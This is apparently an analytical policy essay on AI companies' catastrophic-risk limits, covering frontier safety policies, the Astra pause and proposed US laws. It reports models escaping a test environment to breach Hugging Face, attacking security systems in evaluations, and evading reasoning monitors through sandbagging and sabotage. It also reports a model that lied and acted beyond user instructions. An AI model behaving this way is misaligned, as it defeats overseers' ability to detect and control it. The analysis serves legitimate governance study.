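Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has an unattractive implication here. On a reckless theory, every step in the series is worth taking, so we should give up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, some step is not worth taking, so we should pass up an arbitrarily greater gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

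Strict priority is reckless, since it gives up any certain benefit, however large, for the slightest reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Maximizing expected value with no ceiling on value is also reckless, so people who accept it can hardly reject strict priority on that ground alone. An absolute limit is timid, because a developer at the limit must refuse any gain, however large, that would raise the risk slightly. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's version of strict priority, which puts a ceiling on the value of benefits, is timid too.

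Recklessness would also make a benefit test easy to abuse. Suppose a catastrophe would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives and a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, for an expected loss of 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Its developer could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that the model will let humanity settle the galaxy, adding 10<sup>24</sup> lives. The expected benefit is then 10<sup>15</sup> lives, ten times the expected loss, and nobody could disprove a probability that small. An opponent could equally demand a ban on a spelling checker by claiming a one-in-a-billion chance that it will prevent the same future. This problem arises even though every number here is finite, whereas Weitzman's dismal theorem depended on infinite averages.

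The natural fix is to cap how much any benefit can count. But if the loss from catastrophe stays fixed, the cap also sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, just as a cap of 10 units produced a limit of 1 in 1,000. A benefit test that nobody can exploit by claiming galaxy-scale benefits therefore contains its own absolute limit, though perhaps a much looser one than campaigners want.

### Which versions survive

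Strict priority is mathematically sound, but it fails because it leaves benefits almost no role. If a developer treats it as a goal, it can also require taking the risks that red lines exist to prevent. Supporters of the Seoul promise do not need strict priority, because they can call a 1-in-500 chance of catastrophe unacceptable without objecting to a 1-in-a-trillion chance.

A limit on each model's risk survives the continuity objection, because a practical rule need not match anyone's complete ranking of outcomes. For similar reasons, the jump at the threshold and the coin toss do little to weaken it. The example of the hundred releases is a more serious problem. Every signatory could keep its promise while the world runs a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the limit would not make catastrophe unlikely. Counting the risk to each person separately does not help when every model puts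 everyone at risk. Either τ must be low enough to allow for all future models, or a single risk budget must cover them together.

Even a well-run risk budget is a constraint, so it is also open to the objection that holding back can be more dangerous than proceeding. Keeping the constraint could therefore lead to deaths, though the objection does not show that the constraint is incoherent. A narrow exception for models that clearly lower the total risk would meet much of the objection, provided that someone other than the developer checks the claim.

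## Whether limits have held under pressure at AI companies

A coherent limit is of little use if the company that wrote it deletes it once it becomes hard to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on catastrophic risk from AI, thinks this nearly always happens. After Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause, he wrote that whenever an AI company promises to do something safe but costly later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the remark, along with the only exception Yudkowsky could recall, which was Demis Hassabis turning down higher offers for DeepMind in favor of Google and an ethics board.

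Whether limits hold under pressure is hard to test because they rarely forbid something a company wants to do. Keeping a limit that never does so proves very little. If a company drops a limit shortly before it would get in the way, the company may be avoiding the restriction, or it may have noticed that the limit was badly designed, and the same facts often fit both explanations.

### Slippage in 2025

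Several Seoul signatories failed to keep their easiest promise, which was to publish a framework by February 2025. This would have taken some staff time and forbidden nothing, yet eight of the twenty still had no framework that December. Some of the eight arguably no longer competed at the frontier, which may partly excuse them. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Companies were under little commercial pressure to miss the deadline, so these cases are better evidence of how lightly some of them took the commitments than of what happens when a limit restricts what a company wants to do.

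OpenAI's April 2025 revision came closer to a real test. Its 2023 rule barred the company from deploying a model that still scored High after safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching the High threshold in biology by June 2025, so OpenAI replaced the rule about two months before it might have mattered. OpenAI had good reason to doubt its old scoring method, and the old rule might not have blocked any deployment, since strong filters could have lowered the score. But better measurement did not require the clause, added in the same revision, that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival is careless.

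Anthropic narrowed a security standard just before having to meet it. Its policy at the time defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3 included security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, the company dropped the requirement that this security stop sophisticated insiders, roughly employees with privileged access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

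Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, later gave a milder account. He said staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and that some had never thought it covered sophisticated insiders. He thought it was unrealistic to stop technical employees with authorised access in the time the company had.

The rest of ASL-3 also became binding that month, and Anthropic implemented it. Anthropic says the policy led it to build increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky agrees that the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, because building the filters required help from many teams with other priorities. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company builds, but engineers turned out to be able to build the safeguards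 this one required.

### Anthropic removes its duty to pause

Anthropic's general duty to pause lasted until 24 February 2026 and had never forced the company to stop work. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the duty.

Anthropic's first reason was that tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Second, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt governments to act, but it found that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, it might be impossible for one company to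 meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

This last reason is the most important, but it does not show that the limit was badly designed, because the purpose of an absolute limit is to make a company stop when it cannot make a model safe enough. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and changed the policy before reaching those levels. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the duty. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments, and the company publicly grades its own progress toward them.

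Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, argued that the old policy was already distorting the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross one of the top thresholds within two years. Declaring a threshold crossed would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, potentially for years. This would have come at great cost to the business and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He also thought the distant goals encouraged security projects that were unlikely to succeed, and that ambitious but achievable targets would get more done.

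His first-hand account supports Koessler and colleagues' warning that hard thresholds encourage low estimates. But the pressure arose because Anthropic was assessing its own models, and an outside assessor with no stake in the answer would have felt much less of it. Removing the penalty makes it easier for staff to report a high risk honestly, but it also allows the company to report one and carry on. Chris Painter of METR raised a related worry with TIME magazine, that without thresholds the danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

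Competition was the other pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but denied that the company had made a U-turn.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the company's safety policy tied it to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He thinks the company benefited greatly from these assurances because they made it socially acceptable for people worried about AI to work there.

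When a critic complained that Anthropic's 2023 policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the passage that committed it to pausing. After the February revision, he said that he had been describing the policy's limits and had not meant that Anthropic would never change them.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. Mowshowitz regards that provision as an exception for emergencies and thinks the new position is fundamentally different, because Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold. Karnofsky had always expected large revisions and says he never saw the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally. He was also surprised that critics had given so few specific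 examples of who had promised what to whom.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the original text, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He said this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also disclosed that staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. He could not name a moment when the company decided the old commitments were no longer firm.

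Anthropic seems to have broken a promise, even though the text openly reserved the power it used. People who say "commit" usually mean more than that they will act unless they change their minds, and the company let others rely on that stronger meaning. This seems enough to support the charge, even though Habryka's account of his private conversations rests mainly on his own recollection.

The critics are less hostile to Anthropic's decision to change the policy than their language suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, which he thought much better than changing the rules on the eve of a release. But he argues that readers should now treat the policy as a statement of intent, and that other companies will be less willing to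 accept costs of their own. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow its development significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI tested this prediction six months later.

### OpenAI slows down for Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Astra, an unreleased model, had played no part in the break-in. But on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical ability in cybersecurity, the level at which the company must halt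 development.

OpenAI announced the finding the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It said its framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

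During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller experiments and some Astra training that met the new rules. The company also said from the start that it would eventually release the model, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level by finding unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turning them into working attacks. In the same announcement, it judged its safeguards good enough for release. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the first finding, and restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

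OpenAI had strong reasons to hurry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had just said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. When OpenAI did launch Astra in stages, some users were frustrated at having to wait, and TechRadar reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon.

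There was also pressure to slow down. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed researchers across the industry, and several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more researchers would have left. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down even without a framework, although the framework gave it a level to test against and a reason to act before it was sure.

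### Compliance or a crossed line

The Seoul promise and OpenAI's framework both take safeguards into account, so OpenAI complied if Astra's safeguards reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. If a red line is instead defined as an ability no model may have, OpenAI crossed one and sold the model.

OpenAI's evidence shows a real improvement from its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra. In a set of tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, as its models had done in the Hugging Face incident. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

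These figures do not show that the remaining risk is small. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further filters and account checks that should catch many of them. But the company has not published an estimate of how often an attacker would get past all the safeguards, or of how much harm would follow.

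One layer, the automated monitors OpenAI uses to read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI points out that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is reassuring about Astra's usual behaviour, but less reassuring about whether OpenAI would notice if Astra did misbehave.

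The most reasonable reading is that OpenAI followed its rule as written and judged its own compliance. It worked out what Critical safeguards should involve while a valuable model was on hold for them, and decided within four weeks that it had met the standard. Schelling would have advised defining the safeguards beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, now that models were reaching the levels it had imagined in 2023. A revision could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI had already extended its monitoring and alignment requirements beyond them, but it is uncomfortable that rules are again being decided just as models reach the levels they govern.

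The Astra case shows that a leading company will delay a product for a few weeks to satisfy its own limit, but not what OpenAI would do if the safeguards still fell short after a year.

### A cancelled release and a delayed training run

OpenAI went further with the next version. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

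OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a leading developer giving up a finished product for safety reasons. The loss was probably bearable, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. A model that lies about its work and opens applications without permission is poorly suited to such tasks, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it. OpenAI judged the model against its own overall standard, and outsiders cannot tell which published threshold, if any, it failed.

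Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, but in November it delayed the start of training for its next large model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

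Anthropic's policy did not require any of this. The company had removed its duty to pause but later chose to delay anyway, which supports Karnofsky's view that a developer can act cautiously without such a duty. The delay was modest, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It seems unlikely to be the extended and costly pause that Mowshowitz had in mind.

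Amodei still considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on the company's own judgment, with no threshold that an outsider could check. He also objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as though the risks were fixed, because developers can reduce them. This is a fair criticism of a crude benefit test, but a developer still has to decide whether to proceed with the risk that remains.

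### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic kept a different kind of limit in the same week that it dropped its duty to pause. It had won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, and its model Claude was the first frontier model approved for the government's classified networks. A Fudan University analysis describes two red lines the company attached, which barred customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or building it into fully autonomous weapons.

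In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use, and threatened to cut the company off if it refused. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, two days after the new policy came out. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic went to court and kept both limits.

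The limits held in this case, and few others involve pressure this direct. Mowshowitz, writing about the broken promise, gave the company credit for holding to them. He has more hope for a developer that takes a stand now than for one that says it will take a stand later.

Officials countered that the law already restricts surveillance and weapons, and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate within it. Anthropic's limit on weapons was less absolute than it sounds. Amodei objected that current AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, but he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. Neither limit required Anthropic to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and keeping them did not stop it from training more powerful models.

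### Which limits lasted

The Pentagon dispute is limited evidence that companies keep bans on specific acts better than limits on estimated risk, because companies have dropped other bans on military work. OpenAI removed a general prohibition on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Still, a ban on autonomous weapons is easy to understand, employees and journalists can see whether a company has given way, and the company cannot escape the ban by revising a probability.

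| Limit | Kind | Was it binding? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military uses | Banned use | Probably | Removed, January 2024 |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Banned use | Probably | Removed, February 2025 |
| OpenAI's limit on scores after safeguards | Estimated risk | Not yet | Replaced, April 2025 |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Required safeguards | Yes | Filters built, security standard narrowed, May 2025 |
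| Anthropic's duty to pause | Estimated risk, open-ended | Not yet | Removed, February 2026 |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Banned use | Yes | Kept, February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical rule, applied to Astra | Required safeguards | Yes | Work partly paused, model released after 27 days |
| OpenAI's safety "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra | Unpublished standard | Yes | Release cancelled, September 2026 |

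Only one of the three bans on uses survived, but three cases are too few to show whether such bans generally hold. Every row in the table concerns Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the cases differ in much more than the kind of limit. Google and OpenAI dropped their bans when defence work was becoming more attractive to technology companies, whereas Anthropic kept its limits in a public confrontation where giving way would have embarrassed it. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, so if a developer quietly held back a dangerous model or adjusted a test so that a model would pass, the case would not appear in the table.

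Companies have generally met limits when they could do so within weeks or at a bearable loss. Anthropic gave up government business for its red lines, and OpenAI gave up weeks of research and then a whole release, so Yudkowsky's claim is too strong as a description of these cases. However, the one duty that might have stopped a leading developer for years was removed before it applied. That duty is closer to the Seoul promise than anything else in the record, so its removal deserves more weight than any other row.

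The record on pauses has a similar gap. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were short, and each company controlled when its own would end. Nobody has begun an open-ended pause, so nobody knows how long one would last. We know only that developers have been willing to start short ones. Mowshowitz's contrast between acting now and promising to act later has the same weakness, because people can see when a company breaks a promise but don't count the times it could have taken a stand and didn't.

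Supporters of limits disagree about how much the pauses are worth. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's slowdown in August as a possible guide for the future. She argued that what matters is giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The events of the autumn support his point about predictability, since outsiders could not have predicted from either company's published policy that it would cancel GPT-6.1 Astra or delay a training run.

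None of this suggests that benefit tests hold up better. They have almost no record of producing a refusal, and if a rule has never stopped a company from releasing a product, its record can't show whether the company would follow it under pressure. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and released it nine months later. OpenAI made that decision about a single model, without a published test. Both of the determinations that Anthropic has published under its current policy favoured the company, and its decision to delay training in November did not depend on finding that the risks outweighed the benefits.

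## Whether a rival's conduct should change the limit

Anthropic dropped its duty to pause largely because it expected competitors to carry on without it. The company worried about losing business, but it also argued that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead and everyone is in more danger. If that is right, a limit that applies regardless of what rivals do can raise the risk it is supposed to reduce.

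*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, accepts that this collective action problem is real. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so each may have reason to continue even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

### Why stopping alone might backfire

The argument needs three premises: rivals would continue, they are less careful, and a developer in the lead can use its position to reduce risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent if the careful developer leads and 10 per cent if the careless one does. If nobody pauses, the careless developer has a 20 per cent chance of leading, so the total risk is

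0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%.

If the careful developer pauses, its rival's chance of leading rises to 70 per cent, and the total risk becomes

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.2%.

The pause raises the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, or 240 million expected deaths if a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Under an absolute limit of 1 in 1,000, the careful developer must still stop, because the limit is a constraint on the company, not a goal of lowering total risk. Under a limit on marginal risk, it could continue, since on these figures its work lowers total risk.

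The 3 points are the product of the 50-point shift in who leads and the 6-point gap in how dangerous the two leaders are. If either difference is small, the argument is weak. OpenAI's partial pause in August lasted about four weeks, and it is hard to believe that a delay that short could change anyone's chance of leading by 50 points. The argument is much stronger against the open-ended stop that Anthropic's old policy might have required.

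The premise about leadership has some evidence, mostly from Anthropic. Amodei says that when recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, those firms almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and thinks it works best when the company is in the lead, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to lead makes others race too, and that it could influence them in the same way from second place. Amodei partly agrees, but thinks the influence would be weaker. If it would be only slightly weaker, a careful developer loses less by falling behind than the example assumes.

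### What a pause might set off

The example also assumes that nobody reacts to the pause except by overtaking. Williams and Freund think a pause under Anthropic's old commitment might have pushed governments or other developers to act, because by giving up revenue and its lead, the company would have credibly signaled that it considered the danger serious. They doubt that a company would have the same effect if it described the risk as unacceptably high in a Risk Report and then justified deployment anyway.

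Let *q* be the probability that a pause leads to binding rules for every developer, and suppose those rules would cut the risk to 1 per cent. Pausing is then the safer choice if

*q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 8.2% < 5.2%,

which holds when *q* is above 3/7.2, or about 42 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time moves that figure a long way.

| Assumption changed | Risk without a pause | Risk if a pause brings no rules | Chance of rules needed for a pause to win |
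|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 8.2% | 41.7% |
| The careless developer's risk is 5%, not 10% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| A pause raises the careless developer's chance of leading only to 30% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| The pausing developer is only 60% sure that it is the careful one | 6.6% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Rules have a 20% chance of arriving without a pause | 4.4% | 8.2% | 53.3% |

Nobody has a good estimate of *q*. Political interest grew quickly after OpenAI's slowdown in August, and Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by December, but the slowdown was probably not the main cause. In a September letter to senators, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than fifteen campaign groups cited the summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as their reasons. Voters mattered too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic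 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, read the midterm results as a sign of public unhappiness about AI.

This momentum weakens the case for a lone pause in one respect. If rules are fairly likely to arrive anyway, as in the table's last row, a pause adds less, and the careful developer still loses its lead. But a pause while Congress is drafting might do more than one at another time. The 42 per cent figure would also have looked far too optimistic in February, when Anthropic complained that politicians had lost interest in safety.

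### An argument open to every developer

Each company that uses this argument has to believe that it is more careful than whoever would replace it in the lead. A moderately careful developer can be right about this if its rival is reckless, but the least careful developer can make the same claim and will be wrong. If the developer in the example is mistaken and is itself the one with the 10 per cent risk, the total risk is 8.8 per cent if it carries on and 5.8 per cent if it pauses.

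A developer that is 60 per cent sure it is more careful than its rivals therefore gains little by racing. On average, pausing would raise the risk by only 0.6 points, and a 1-in-10 chance of binding rules would be enough to justify pausing. Sixty per cent may be too high for a company that is judging itself, has investors, and knows its own safeguards well but sees its rivals' only from outside.

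Marginal-risk reasoning can also miss the total risk. Suppose five companies each offer a model that would give terrorists the same help with a weapon. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, so the marginal risk of each is zero, however large the danger from all five.

Total risk can also climb under a marginal limit. Suppose attackers always use the most helpful model available, so that the overall risk from misuse equals that of the most dangerous model. If every developer respects an absolute limit of 0.1 per cent, the overall risk never exceeds 0.1 per cent, no matter how many models they release. If the limit applies to marginal risk instead, the first developer may release a model with a risk of 0.09 per cent. A rival may then release one with a risk of 0.18 per cent, since it adds only 0.09 percentage points, and the first developer may follow with one at 0.27 per cent. If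 this continues, the risk reaches 1.8 per cent after 20 releases and 9 per cent after 100, although every developer has complied with the limit.

A fixed baseline, like the ones companies already use for some capability thresholds, would prevent this. So would a ceiling on the model's own risk, similar to the risk ceiling in American pesticide law.

Still, marginal risk is sometimes the right measure. If a rival has already published the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them, and a developer that withholds an equally capable model with better safeguards protects no one from that danger. A prediction that a rival will release such a model next year is different, because the developer might influence what the rival does, and acting on the prediction may help make it true. Anthropic's policy refers to risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, which fits published weights much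 better than a predicted release.

Williams and Freund see another danger in escape clauses. A company that promised to pause unless its marginal risk was small would have an incentive to argue that the risk was small "even when it wasn't". They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and invoked the clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. Their first reaction to the last option was rather negative, but they prefer it because it is honest about what the company would do.

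Their reasoning about honesty is persuasive, but Anthropic still has an incentive to make a flattering comparison, since it may still rely on marginal risk and still makes the estimate itself. Its duty to acknowledge significant absolute risk makes such a comparison easier to spot. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without copying the added disclosure.

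### Promising to stop if others stop

A developer that fears being overtaken can promise to pause on condition that its rivals do. Suppose both developers in the example stop for a year and research halves the danger from each. The careless one's chance of leading stays at 20 per cent, so the risk falls to

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%,

half of what it was. If the careless developer secretly carries on, the careful one's research helps only a little, and the risk is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10%, or 7.6 per cent. On these figures a joint pause is worth joining if the rival is at least 48 per cent likely to keep its word. Inspectors inside both companies could raise that likelihood considerably.

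An escape clause ("we stop unless rivals continue") and a conditional promise ("we stop if rivals stop") can require the same thing when everyone's conduct is visible. When a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing, it must still stop under the escape clause but not under the conditional promise. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's revision as a move from the first kind of commitment to the second, from strong safeguards that it could lower to weaker ones that it may have to strengthen. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so whether a company has to stop will often depend on which kind of commitment it made.

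In September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest American labs all said, within nine hours, that they favoured going slower. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wanted companies to make models more capable at a slower rate, so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, answered that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

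If they meant it, the premise that rivals would carry on is much weaker than in February, at least among these four. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were a bid for regulation that suited them. Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed one training run. But a chief executive can endorse a slower pace without giving a number, and Berkowitz doubted that the four agreed on what "slow" meant. An explicit pact between competitors to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law, which is a reasonable reason to want a statute.

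Williams and Freund also conclude that a company that says it cannot stop alone, and that only collective action will work, should by its own logic push hard for binding rules. In March they thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of that.

### When could a government block a model?

A law that binds every developer in a country removes the main excuse for not stopping, because no domestic rival can take the lead by ignoring the rule. Whether the law also contains a limit like the one in the Seoul promise depends on its test for blocking a model, and current proposals differ widely on that test.

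| Proposal or law | Status in early December 2026 | When the government may step in | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November principles | Outline | When training looks too risky, or AI is improving itself too fast | Neither, mainly a limit on speed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | When a model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous; at once in an emergency | Could become an absolute limit |
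| MONITOR Act | Bill | Before release, which needs approval | Neither in itself |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | When a model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | Neither |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Under revision | When a court finds an imminent risk of serious harm and has considered the harm of blocking | Threshold plus a benefit test |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | After a developer breaks disclosure or reporting duties | Neither |

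Amodei's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors with little human involvement. Under his outline, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants the risks to be "very small" but sets no threshold. A waiting period is easy to check and leaves no room to argue that a model's benefits justify an exception, but it would delay a safe model just as long as one with a 1-in-10 chance of causing catastrophe.

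The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Seoul promise. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the strongest of the three bills in Congress. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Whether these powers amount to an absolute limit depends on standards that nobody has written. A regulator could accept a risk partly because the model is so useful, unless the standards expressly excluded benefits from the decision, as British safety regulators did for their top region of risk.

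The act's emergency power has a different trigger. It would let officials stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI objects that this phrase calls for a judgement rather than a measurement. It makes the same objection to "emergency", the condition under which California officials want their state to be able to order a shutdown. "Immediate" also fits these risks poorly. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years is far above any limit discussed so far, but a court might well decide that the danger isn't immediate. The emergency power would apply almost at once, while most of the act's other measures would take effect after 18 months.

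Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. A developer would have to persuade the government before releasing a model, whereas under a blocking power the government has to notice the danger and act. But licensing works with either rule, as drug and nuclear regulators show. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also lets the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three. Officials would have no binding standard for deciding when to block a model.

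Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's test is what a system can do rather than the risk that remains after safeguards, so it could apply to a well-guarded model as easily as a poorly guarded one.

### Anthropic's draft and the harm of blocking

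Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is the only one of these proposals known to direct a decision-maker to consider the downsides of stopping. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

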